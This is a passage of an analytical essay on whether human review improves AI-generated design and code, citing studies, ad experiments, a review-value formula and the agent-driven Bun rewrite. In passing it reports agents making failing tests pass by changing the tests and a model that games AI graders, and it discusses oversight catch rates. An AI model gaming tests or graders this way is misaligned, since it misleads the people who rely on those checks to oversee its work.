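Merali concludes that people settled for a fixed standard and lowered the best answers towards their own level. The bonus scheme could have encouraged people to settle, since it paid nothing extra for a 6 or a 7. But the scheme can't be the whole explanation, because 4.35 is below the grade that earned the bonus. Many people with the strongest models could have doubled their pay by giving the model the task and submitting its answer unchanged.

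They might not have done so for several reasons. The model-only answers came from separate runs, so the participants may never have seen anything as good. Someone who asked a chatbot to improve one paragraph wouldn't have seen what it could do with the full task. Some may also have wanted to avoid handing in obvious AI text. Work graded 0 or 1 earned nothing, and Merali says that such grades typically reflected ignored instructions or "evidence of bot usage". Participants who knew this had a reason to rewrite good sentences that sounded like AI.

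These numbers are also imprecise. The model-only results come from 109 graded answers from 11 models, about ten per model. The line for people with AI is flat, but the data would also fit a rise of about a quarter of a grade per tenfold increase in computing power, half the rise for models alone. Still, the gap at the top is large and unlikely to be only noise.

The main limitation for design review is that Merali's participants produced work rather than approving a finished answer. In the task closest to a review, managers had to check a junior analyst's report, which looked AI-written, against two official documents and correct it. Merali left this task out of the comparison with models working alone because it required outside files.

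### Too much trust in a better model

Merali's participants may have interfered too much. A company can also lose when reviewers do too little, even if they never damage good work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show how this could happen with a mathematical model. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then reviews the output and repairs it if necessary. The chance that the project succeeds is:

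Chance of success = 1 − e^(−a − t)

Here a is the AI's ability at this kind of task and t is the time the worker spends on review. Her hours are limited, so longer reviews mean fewer projects. She chooses t to complete as many successful projects as she can, based on her belief about a, which may be wrong.

Suppose she works 40 hours a week, each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of review repairs 63% of the AI's failures. The last column shows what happens if her estimate of a is always about 2.4 times the true value.

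| AI's success rate without review | Rate the overconfident worker believes | Successful projects a week with accurate beliefs | Successful projects a week with overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no useful AI) | 0% | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 10% | 22% | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| 25% | 50% | 14.8 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 81% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

In the third row, the worker thinks the AI gets half the projects right, so she stops reviewing and rushes through 40, of which 30 fail. She would have achieved more with no AI at all. By the last row, the AI is good enough that skipping review is the best policy, so her mistake no longer does any harm. The danger therefore comes when the AI is good enough to tempt people to stop checking but not good enough to justify it. A worker who underrates the AI also achieves less than she could, because she reviews for too long, but a better AI never makes her results worse.

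Qi and Wang did not test their model on real workers, and it leaves out some of the harm a failure can do. In the model, a failed project wastes only the time spent on it, whereas a broken checkout page also loses sales. Review can only help in the model, so the model can't reproduce the drop that Merali found. To fix the two problems, one group should check more and the other should interfere less. Both would benefit from knowing how often the AI is right on their own kind of work.

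Accurate beliefs may not be enough if reviewers are employees. In the discussion that Wharton Human AI Research summarises, Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School points out that careful inspection finds less as AI improves. Workers can see that a thorough check will probably find nothing, so a company has to pay more to keep them thorough.

### Advertisements in front of real customers

Advertising gives a more direct test on design work because platforms can count clicks. But the experiments combined people and AI in different ways, and most of these combinations did not involve a person reviewing an AI's work.

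NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes research by Anindya Ghose and colleagues in which visual advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts. Expert advertisements that AI had modified did no better than the originals, apparently because the existing design limited what the AI could do. Since the AI was editing a person's work, this result doesn't show what happens when a person edits an AI's design.

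The same applies to an online retailer's test in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), one of the few that measured sales. AI rewrote sellers' product titles for Google advertisements. Sales fell slightly, as did the share of visitors who bought and the value of their baskets, but none of these changes was statistically reliable. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), teams of two people and teams of one person and an AI made advertisements for the social media platform X. After 4.9 million views, the advertisements from the two kinds of team showed no general difference in clicks.

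Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to review in *AI in disguise*. In 2023 the advertising platform Taboola gave its customers a free AI image generator that offered several pictures to choose from. A person had therefore chosen every AI picture from the tool before the public saw it.

Overall, people clicked on 0.76% of the AI advertisements they saw and 0.65% of the human-made ones. But this difference could have come from the kinds of companies and campaigns that used the tool. The researchers therefore compared advertisements that the same company started on the same day in the same campaign, which gave them 1,186 small natural experiments. In these, AI and human-made pictures did about equally well. In campaigns aimed at purchases, the kind of picture also had no reliable effect on the share of clicks that led to a purchase.

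AI pictures were clicked more often than human-made ones when they didn't look like AI. Exner and colleagues asked five people to rate each picture. AI pictures that the raters took for human work, or were unsure about, got clicks 0.79% of the time, compared with 0.62% for those that looked artificial. A reviewer could therefore reject anything that looks AI-made. But the advertisers had already chosen these pictures, and about 41% of them still looked AI-made to the raters. Either the advertisers didn't notice or they didn't think it mattered. The image generator was very weak by current standards, so pictures that look AI-made are probably rarer now.

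Newer systems have done better against human designers. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports an Instagram test by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura for a company that sells outdoor activities. Their system's pictures had a click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's pictures and 0.78% for those of an AI system built only to make attractive pictures. Eighteen months later, without retraining, the system still had a higher click rate than the company's current human-made campaign, at 3.38% compared with 3.24%, but its relative lead over human-made ads had shrunk from about 51% to 4%.

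The company's pictures also had to meet its brand standards. According to the abstract of *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, the system used one network to predict how well a picture would perform and another to predict whether it would be acceptable for the brand. The second network was already doing part of a brand reviewer's job, though whether a picture is acceptable for the brand is a narrower question than whether it serves the company's strategy.

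Tests at Meta found gains of a similar size. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) sent 50 versions of a marketing email to 5.1 million people. People wrote ten of them. AI, guided by a ranking model trained on earlier tests, developed the other 40 from human-written versions. The best AI version got 45% more opens than the best human one. In two smaller tests, the best AI version led by 47% for a push notification and 36% for another email.

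Some of this lead comes from having more attempts. AI supplied 80% of the main test's entries and took 80% of the top ten places, as expected if authorship made no difference. All of the top six were AI versions, but that would happen by chance about one time in four. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human one. The AI's advantage was that it could easily produce many versions, a few of them excellent, and a live test could find those few.

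People reviewed the emails before Meta sent them, but Lee and colleagues did not test the ones that the reviewers removed. The reviewers might have prevented an embarrassing email, removed one that would have performed best, or both. The ranking model's results show how hard it is to pick winners in advance. The email it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and its top ten included none of the six that beat the best human version. If the reviewers predicted no better than the model, they should have removed only unacceptable emails and let the rest be tested.

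A company can also easily raise opens and clicks in ways it may regret, such as with an alarming subject line. None of these tests compared the results of an AI's first choice with those of the version a reviewer would have chosen, so none measured what review adds.

### What one review is worth

A company can estimate the value of a review without waiting for such a test. Suppose the agent has finished its automatic checks and the manager can approve or reject a page. On average, her review is worth:

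V = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·D − c

In this formula:

- p is the share of bad pages left after the automatic checks
- h is the share of those that she catches
- L is the loss she avoids with each catch
- f is the rate at which she wrongly rejects good pages
- D is the cost of a wrong rejection, such as a delay or a weaker replacement
- c is the cost of the review itself

Review pays if V is above zero, which happens when p is greater than (f·D + c) ÷ (h·L + f·D). Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of bad pages, which would each cost the shop £1,000. She wrongly rejects 10% of good pages at a cost of £200 each, and each review costs £50. Then review pays only if more than about 9.7% of the pages are bad. If she catches only 35% of bad pages, the threshold rises to about 19%.

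Setting c to zero shows when even a free review would do more harm than good. The table gives both thresholds, again using invented figures.

| Case | Review does more good than harm if the share of bad items is above | Review also covers its cost above |
|---|---|---|
| She catches 70%, and a bad page costs £1,000 | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| She catches 35%, and a bad page costs £1,000 | 5.4% | 19% |
| She catches 70%, and a bad banner costs £100 | 22% | 78% |
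| She catches 70%, and a page that breaks the law costs £50,000 | 0.06% | 0.2% |

Nielsen argues that people make the result worse, which in the first case is true only when fewer than 2.8% of pages are bad. The separate argument that people cost too much still holds between 2.8% and 9.7%, where the manager improves what the shop releases, but the improvement is worth less than her time costs.

He illustrates the second argument with an AI that is right 95% of the time and a human–AI team that is right 96% of the time but needs half an hour of expensive labour. He says a company will rightly choose full automation, but whether that is the right choice depends on what a mistake costs. If the half-hour costs £25, the extra percentage point of accuracy is worth paying for whenever a mistake costs more than £2,500. A mistake on a banner rarely costs that much, but a checkout page that hides a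 delivery charge might.

Better automatic checks reduce p, so they can make review a waste of money even if the reviewer stays the same. They can also change h, because they change which defects remain. If scripts and judge models remove broken forms and unreadable text, the remaining defects may be harder for a person to see, which would lower h. But if most of the remaining defects are poor fits with the shop's strategy, and the manager knows that strategy well, h could rise.

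Companies will probably overestimate V, because they notice the bad pages a reviewer catches and seldom see the good ones she rejects. The shop could estimate f by showing a few rejected pages to a small share of its visitors, if those pages are safe and legal.

### Would a senior designer do better?

The evidence against reviewers may not apply to senior designers, who were rare or absent in the studies. The pooled experiments tested doctors, students and online workers, among others, and Merali tested consultants, analysts and managers.

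There is some evidence that professional designers improve AI-made pages. In the Apple study, researchers preferred the designers' edited versions to the AI-written originals 76% of the time. The sample was small and the generator is now old, but the comparison tests the relevant skill. The finding may also fit Merali's results, in which people improved the work of the weaker models.

Seniority alone is a poor guide, though. In the pooled experiments, it mattered a lot whether participants were better than the AI at the task, but the type of participant made no reliable difference. Professionals often disagreed in the designers' TASTE dataset, so a job title doesn't guarantee accurate judgement. A company could ask its reviewer to predict the results of live tests and compare her predictions with the judge model's.

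A second reply is that graders' scores and click counts don't measure how well a design fits a business's strategy. If the founder of the shoe shop removes the countdown clock from the boot page, an outside grader might not see the point and sales might fall, even though the shop is better off. Part of the harm that a study attributes to reviewers could then be a loss they chose to accept. This is a serious gap in the advertising tests, which recorded clicks and occasionally purchases but not effects on the brand.

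Merali's participants, however, had no private knowledge to contribute, because their companies were fictional and the task descriptions supplied the relevant facts. The reply is a good reason not to apply the result to a founder who knows her business, but it gives no reason to think that the participants' work was better than its grades indicated.

Approving also differs from editing, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject a page can't turn an excellent one into an average one. At worst she holds back a good page, and the formula includes that loss. This weakens the comparison with Merali's participants, who wrote the final text themselves. It weakens the evidence from the pooled experiments less, because people in them mostly accepted or overruled an AI's answer, and their involvement still made the results worse when the AI was better.

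The shop's manager can also ask for changes, so she runs both risks. She could limit the second by having the agent test the original page against her revised one, instead of assuming that hers is better.

The same idea would let the shop measure her whole contribution. Whenever she and the agent prefer different designs, the shop could toss a coin to decide whose choice goes live. It can ignore the cases where they agree, because her review changes nothing there. The shop might have an answer within months for banners, which are cheap to make and numerous, but a small shop might never have enough visitors to get one for checkout pages.

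## What happens to review when agents produce more than people can check?

If the shoe shop makes banners in large numbers, the manager will run out of time to review them. Suppose she needs six minutes to read a banner, open the product page it links to and think about whether it suits the shop. In six hours she can check 60. If agents produce 400 a day, she can check 15% of them or give each one 54 seconds.

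The shortage is most serious if the shop wants to use all 400 banners, for example one for each combination of shoe and audience. If they are 400 drafts of the same banner, the agent can cut them to three and leave her with 18 minutes of work, though she then depends on its selection. The shop could also order fewer, but output tends to grow when it is easy to produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The shop would need nearly seven people to review 400 banners a day properly, and an eightfold increase would raise that to 53.

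If one reviewer had to review every banner in full, her backlog would grow by 340 banners a day. After a five-day week, she would have 28 working days of reviewing left.

### A glance at everything or a proper look at a few

Whether she should review more banners for less time each depends on how quickly she notices problems. Suppose 20 of the 400 banners are bad, six minutes of review catches a bad one 70% of the time, and each minute catches the same share of the bad banners that earlier minutes missed. The last column also assumes that she spends the first 45 seconds on each banner working out what it is for and can't catch any problems during that time.

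| How she spends six hours | Bad banners caught | Caught if the first 45 seconds go on getting oriented |
|---|---|---|
| 54 seconds on each of the 400 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Six minutes on a random 60 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Six minutes on 60 that an automatic check flagged, which include half of the bad ones | 7 | 7 |

If a reviewer can start judging at once, looking briefly at every design works better than looking carefully at a random few, because the first minute of attention is the most productive. Brief looks probably work for defects such as unreadable text. Judging strategic fit takes longer to begin, because she has to recall what the shop has promised and to whom, so 54 seconds per design leaves almost no time for the judgement itself.

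The flag doesn't have to be very good to beat the glance in the middle column. The 60 flagged banners need to include only five of the 20 bad ones, and a random 60 would include three on average. But even the best option in the table lets 13 bad banners through, so a shop that can't tolerate that has to improve the agent or make fewer banners.

### Agreeing with the machine

These figures assume that she judges independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, could lower her catch rate further.

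In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

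Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have given in more than 7% of the time when its advice was wrong. Time pressure left the rate about the same but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The evidence for larger errors is weak because it comes from simple averages in a reduced sample.

Other research suggests that automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, depends heavily on the reviewer's situation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies that gave experts tasks from their own jobs, which included all four that found no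 bias.

This is reassuring for a manager who reviews three checkout pages for her own shop. It's less reassuring for someone who reviews 400 banners a day, because a heavy enough workload gives an expert the same reason to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

The newsletter AI For Humans reports a study of 1,053 testers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for permission at each step. People approving commands one at a time caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, while an automatic safety check caught 89%. Anthropic made the automatic mode the default from 14 August 2026.

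Catch rates alone don't show which check is better, since a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Still, a person's approval click adds very little if it catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the person and the automatic check make independent mistakes, using both catches 90.5%, compared with 89% for the automatic check alone. If the manager also caught only 13.6% of bad checkout pages, the formula for the value of a review implies that a £50 review would pay for itself only if about 45% of the pages were bad.

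Design review will probably work better than this, because a manager opens a page to judge it, while a person who has asked an agent to finish a job mostly wants to get past the next prompt. But the manager's review could gradually become a series of prompts that she also wants to get past.

### Polish used to be evidence

AI-made work can also discourage questions by looking finished. AI Guild Blue's *Design the Review, Not the Output* (2026) retells a designer's story about a prototype for reassigning work in bulk. Nobody at the review noticed that the sequence of steps was wrong, and the designer blamed this on how polished the prototype looked. That is one person's explanation after the event, and the reviewers might have missed the same mistake in a rough sketch.

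The explanation is plausible, though, because reviewers once had good reason to treat polish as a sign of thought. When realistic text and careful spacing took two days, a team seldom spent that time on a design whose basic steps it hadn't discussed. Reviewers could reasonably save time by assuming that someone had settled the larger questions. An agent produces the same finish in minutes, whether or not anyone has settled them, so reviewers who still make that assumption miss mistakes.

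### How much people review now

According to Nielsen's August 2026 summary of one finding, workers delegate whole tasks to AI but "rarely" review the output. This seems to contradict Rivera and Russi's survey, in which most design practitioners spent more time judging AI output than creating their own work.

The two findings may differ partly because evaluating designs is a recognised part of a designer's job, while checking summaries may not be part of an office worker's. They also measure different things. If a team doubles its reviewing time while its output grows eightfold, each item gets on average a quarter as much reviewing time as before. The designers could therefore spend most of the day reviewing and still barely look at many of the results.

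Company statements are no more precise about review. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review this code after AI generates it. "Review" could mean an hour's study or a quick approval, and that difference matters more than whether the step formally exists.

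Experienced users may also approve more without looking, sometimes for good reasons. Osmani writes that when a substantial change passes its automatic checks, and he has perhaps checked it by hand too, he feels more comfortable giving the agent more freedom on the next similar task in the same project.

That is a sensible way to build trust, but the trust depends on checks he made earlier. Once he stops checking, he no longer learns whether the agent still deserves that trust, and a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task could make his experience out of date. The same would apply to a manager who stopped opening banners after 500 good ones.

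### A million lines in eleven days

Software teams faced this problem before designers did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) shows in unusual detail what can replace reading the work. It describes how Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust from another programming language. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

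Over 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 Claude agents at a time rewrote the old program's 535,496 lines of Zig code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors automatically. The finished change added just over a million lines. Sumner would have needed almost 12 days to read them at one line a second without sleeping.

Instead, he concentrated on the instructions. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig into Rust, and had it write up the results as a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. He read the guide, then had the agents translate three files before letting them start on all 1,448.

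For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it would fail. These reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code handed memory to another program to close later, but released it immediately. The code looked plausible and the compiler accepted it. The reviewing agent saw that the program would use the memory after releasing it, then release it again.

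The most important safeguard was an existing set of tests. On one type of computer, it contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new version only after all the tests passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped or deleted.

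When a problem recurred, he changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when the agents began writing long comments to justify awkward workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite but not after it, and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and he says "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest public release. This supports the claim that people were using the rewrite, but doesn't show that it was free of errors.

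The writers and reviewers all came from one family of models, so they may all miss some faults that the tests don't catch either. The team has since added automatic tests that continuously feed the program unusual input. When these tests find a fault, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. When Sumner wrote, this process had led to about 15 fixes, few enough for people to read.

The whole rewrite would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He thinks the realistic alternative was no rewrite at all, rather than one that people had read carefully. That weakens the objection that dropping line-by-line review lowered the standard, because the old program regularly had memory errors too.

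### Steering is different from reading

Figures from Google DeepMind seem to suggest that people are still much more involved than this. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some components of AI research "but humans remain involved". Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on whether AI now improves itself, gives internal DeepMind figures for September. AI completed 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to add a change to the shared code were fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the agent over several rounds or rewrote central parts.

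"Fully autonomous" here means that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The 88% therefore measures how often people steered the work, not whether they inspected the result. Someone could give an agent one instruction and still read every line of the final code.

By this definition, Sumner's rewrite would almost certainly count as steered. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents, reading samples of their output and changing their instructions. But he can't have read most of what they wrote. The Bun project is therefore consistent with the DeepMind figure, and neither is evidence that people must inspect every result or that they have nothing left to do.

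OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work. It reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. If the shoe shop worked this way, the manager would choose which campaigns to run and judge their results, but she might never open most of the banners.

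Osmani thinks it unrealistic for people to read all the code that agents now generate. He describes how Vercel, a company that hosts websites, sorts every agent run into one of four groups. Only runs marked "success" go into production. A run is "flawed" if the agent built the wrong thing or lacked context, "blocked" if the agent lacked something such as a password, and "manual" if the agent reached a step it isn't allowed to take alone. People can then focus on the runs that need their attention, as long as the sorting is right.

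### Why a shop can't simply copy Bun

Sumner could skip reading the code because the old program defined what the new one should do. A shop could use the same method to move its checkout page to new software. An agent could compare every screen and error message before and after the move, and nobody would need to inspect the ones that matched.

A new page has no earlier version to match. The shop can still test whether the page accepts valid postcodes, and once the founder has written down "no discounts", the shop can test for that too. But most of what makes a page suit the shop has no test, and much of it hasn't been written down.

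Tests can also give false reassurance. Osmani warns that an agent may make a failing test pass by changing the test. He also imagines asking an agent to add a sign-in option to an app whose screen has room for only three. To make space, the agent removes an existing option that customers wanted. Removing it is a design decision, although the agent may treat it as a programming detail.

The other difference is how people find mistakes after release. When a rewritten program crashes, someone reports it, so a count of 19 known regressions is informative even if it is incomplete. But a customer who loses interest because a banner makes £600 boots look cheap leaves without telling the shop why, so the shop could make strategic mistakes every day without knowing of any.

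The precedent therefore supports replacing human inspection for defects where good tests exist. It supports releasing new designs without human review much less strongly when the main risk is poor fit. Banners for ordinary shoes are probably the best place for a shop to try this, because each mistake does little harm and the shop can withdraw a banner within minutes.

### Directions before detail

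When a manager can't inspect everything, the agent can make her review time more useful. According to AI Guild Blue's summary, Nielsen argues in his roundup of 16 October 2026 that the productivity of AI work depends on the total effort of generating, reviewing and repairing it. The output should therefore show the reviewer the most important decisions first. The agent should present a few distinct directions with the assumptions behind them, and work out the details only after a person has chosen one.

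For the checkout page, the agent might offer three rough sketches:

- a page that lets people buy without an account, on the assumption that they leave because they don't want to register
- a page that puts the returns policy beside the "Pay" button, on the assumption that they worry about the fit
- a page that shows the delivery charge at the start, on the assumption that the final price surprises them

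The manager can dispute these assumptions using what she knows. She may know, for example, that customers ring the shop's call centre about delivery charges every day. If she were shown three finished pages instead of sketches, she would be more likely to compare the colours. Three sketches at six minutes each take 18 minutes of her time per project, so she could set the direction for 20 projects in a day.

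The sketches also restore some of the roughness that once invited questions. But they can't reveal problems that arise only when the agent fills in the details, such as an instalment button it adds later. She also sees only the directions the agent thought of. If customers are leaving because the site is slow, all three sketches are wrong, yet choosing among them may make her more confident that the agent has understood the problem.

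Katie Dill, head of design at the payments company Stripe, would put more effort into judging the finished product. According to AI Guild Blue, she wants the people who filter the output to experience it as users would, instead of skimming it as reviewers. This should reveal much of what a sketch doesn't show. It also takes longer per design, so a team that follows her advice will have to review fewer designs.

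### Review by risk

A shop can save its longest reviews for the designs that could do the most harm. Osmani does this with software, giving more attention to projects with real customers, payments and subscriptions than to demonstrations such as an app for browsing films.

He also sets what he calls a verification budget for automatic checks, since they take time too. Quick checks run early and often, and slow ones wait until a change is nearly ready. In one of his trials, a search feature that passed without rejections took seven minutes, while a favourites feature took 56, with two rejections and one decision by a person.

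The shop's rule might be that the manager reviews anything that changes a price, a promise or the payment process, and lets other banners go out unreviewed. This rule can miss risks that nobody foresaw, as well as harm that builds up across many individually harmless banners. One banner about a sale on laces does no damage, but 300 of them could make the shop look like a discounter. Nobody would notice this by reviewing banners one at a time, so the manager should occasionally look at a week's banners together.

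### Random samples

A random sample can reveal problems that nobody foresaw. If the manager checks 60 of the day's 400 banners at random and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% are bad.

That still allows up to about 18 bad banners a day. It also assumes she recognises every bad one she sees. If she catches only 70% of them, the limit rises to about 27.

Her estimate improves as she checks more banners. After 20 such days she will have checked 1,200, and if all were good and she missed nothing, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.25% of all the banners are bad. This only works if the agent stays the same, so she has to start again if the model or the brief changes.

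Sampling is a good way to measure how often the agent makes mistakes, but it is likely to miss a rare, disastrous one. If one of the 400 banners makes an illegal claim, the sample has only a 15% chance of including it. A shop that relies on samples needs a separate check for the few kinds of mistake that are unacceptable even once.

### Reviewing the rubric

By correcting the rubric instead of a single banner, a manager can improve all 400 banners and the next day's too. Sumner's rule about long comments had this advantage, and the founder's rule against hurrying customers would too.

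Sensible words in a rubric can have effects nobody expects, as "museum quality" did in the Anthropic engineer's. The founder's rule might lead the agent to remove a sale's end date, which customers need to know. Rereading the rubric won't reveal this, so somebody has to look at the resulting designs.

Sumner's trial with three files suggests a way to do so with little effort. After each change to the rubric, the manager could compare a dozen banners made under the old version with a dozen made under the new one. She should also prevent agents from editing the rubric themselves, for the same reason that Osmani watches for agents that change tests.

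### Can someone who only reviews still judge?

All these forms of review depend on a person who can recognise a good design, and many people learned to do that by designing things themselves. If agents do the designing, existing reviewers might lose this ability and new ones might never develop it.

Osmani gives a similar example. He approved an agent's change that let users of an app mark their favourites. The tests passed, and the feature seemed to work when he tried it in a browser. A couple of days later, he wanted to adjust what happened when someone tapped the icon and found he couldn't explain how the feature worked. He had to go through it step by step before he could tell the agent what to change.

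He lacked knowledge of this particular product, not general engineering ability, and he recovered that knowledge by studying the code. His experience is still relevant to design because judging whether a design fits a company's strategy also requires specific knowledge. A manager who approves banners for a year without working on any may no longer know why the shop describes its boots as it does.

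Sumner's experience suggests why practice in making things might matter for directing agents. He wrote the first version of Bun himself over a year, beginning with a line-by-line translation of another program. He learned from that translation that it is better to convert everything at once than piece by piece, and he organised the agents' work accordingly. Someone who had only approved other people's code would have had to learn this another way. This is only one case, though, and an unusually skilled engineer might have made a good decision without the earlier project.

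People could also learn faster by reviewing designs than by making them. A designer might finish a few banners a week, while a reviewer sees 60 a day and could learn from all of them if she found out how they performed. Reviewers usually don't get that feedback. In the human–AI experiments, feedback was associated with somewhat more synergy.

This evidence is thin, and the question will take years to answer because nearly all of today's senior reviewers learned by making things. Meanwhile, the shop can test its own manager. It could put three banners with known flaws among the 60 she checks each day, without telling her which they are, and show her afterwards what she missed. After 20 working days, it would know her catch rate to within about 12 percentage points. Repeating the test every few months, with new flaws of similar difficulty, would show whether she was getting better or worse.

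## How soon could machine judgement overtake human reviewers?

The shop could plant flaws in some banners and track what share its manager catches over the years. It could give the same banners to a judge model, plot both catch rates, and estimate when the lines cross. For design as a whole, there is very little data on how well models catch flaws over time, so forecasts rest on experts' guesses and on trends in other fields.

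### Nielsen's guesses

In November 2025, Nielsen forecast that by 2030 a second AI system would sort through an AI's ideas in many creative tasks where people do so now. Its developers would train it on aesthetic and strategic goals, which people would define instead of picking the results. The forecast therefore depends on someone being able to state the strategic goals well enough to train a model on them, which was the difficulty with the boot page.

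He made more detailed guesses in *Estimating AI's Rate of Progress with UX Design and Research Methods* (2025), which sorts design skills by how quickly he expects AI to improve at them.

| Expected progress | Skill |
|---|---|
| Fast | Interviewing users, analysing surveys and other work that is purely language |
| Fast | Predicting general human reactions, such as which of two designs people find more attractive |
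| Fast to medium | Running usability sessions and spotting problems from what users do |
| Medium | Turning known problems into good solutions |
| Medium to slow | Inspecting an interface without users and judging how serious each problem is |
| Slow | Simulating in detail how people use a product, especially in specialised fields |

His list depends on how much the AI has to predict. When the AI watches real users struggle with a form, it only has to understand what is happening. A reviewer usually has no users to watch and has to predict where they would struggle, so the skill closest to review is in the slower half of the list.

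Nielsen puts choosing the more attractive of two posters in the faster half, because he thinks evolution largely determines what people find attractive. That is hard to reconcile with the TASTE dataset, in which two professional designers chose the same design in only about 58% of pairs. Shared biology may explain why everyone dislikes a terrible poster, but it doesn't seem to determine which of two decent ones is better.

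He gave no dates for the individual skills, but offered to look at the list again in 2030 and said he would be very happy if 80% of it turned out right.

### A sealed test, repeated every year

Nielsen would rather have measurements than guesses, and he challenged researchers to collect them. His plan has five steps:

1. Build a clickable prototype, protect it with a password so that no future model trains on it, and add screenshots and a specification.
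2. Have at least ten usability experts inspect it, and combine their findings, because experts tend to notice different problems.
3. Watch at least 20 people use it, to learn which problems really trouble users.
4. Write a scoring guide that rewards genuine problems, correct ranking by severity and useful recommendations, and that penalises false alarms.
5. Every year for at least three years, give the same material to the best models on sale and score their reports.

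The third step lets the test detect a model that has overtaken people. If the experts' list were the only answer key, a model would lose marks for finding a real problem that all ten experts had missed. The recordings of users could show that the model was right.

None of the design benchmarks described so far follows this plan, because each tested a group of models only once. A team that began as soon as Nielsen published the idea would have at most two rounds of results by now and would not have three years of results until 2028.

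Researchers could see a trend sooner by also testing older models that are still available. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) did this for a different skill, designing AI experiments, by testing 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight private tasks. A design laboratory could do the same with a sealed prototype and, within weeks, have data covering several years of model releases.

### Better makers make judging harder

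Progress in making things is easier to see than progress in judging them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model could build a website and check that all its features worked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

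In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* went further, describing the newer models' professional work as matching industry standards. In an independent trial the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch's work isn't design, and OpenAI was describing its own product. The share of agents' paid design jobs that clients accept, measured every few months, would be much better evidence than either.

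In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one person's reading of early reactions, but it matters for Nielsen's forecast. If the system that makes designs learns to produce what the filtering system rates highly, the filter has to improve just to stay as useful as it was.

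Judging also gets harder as the agents that generate designs improve. When fewer of their pages are broken, more of the machine judge's work is close comparisons, where models have scored worst. The judge's accuracy could therefore stay flat for years even as its ability improves.

### Fast progress when results come back

Sherburn's test shows how quickly one kind of judgement has improved. A model acting as the researcher receives a fixed problem, designs an experiment, sees the result and decides what to try next. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments, so the test mainly measures the choice of experiments. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a powerful AI chip or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

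Efficiency is measured by how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert on a task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. At least two experts tried each task and only the best attempt counted, so the comparison was fairly strict.

The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, equivalent to a sixteenfold rise in a year. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. But measured by final scores, the models' performance has doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date, a rise of about 77% a year.

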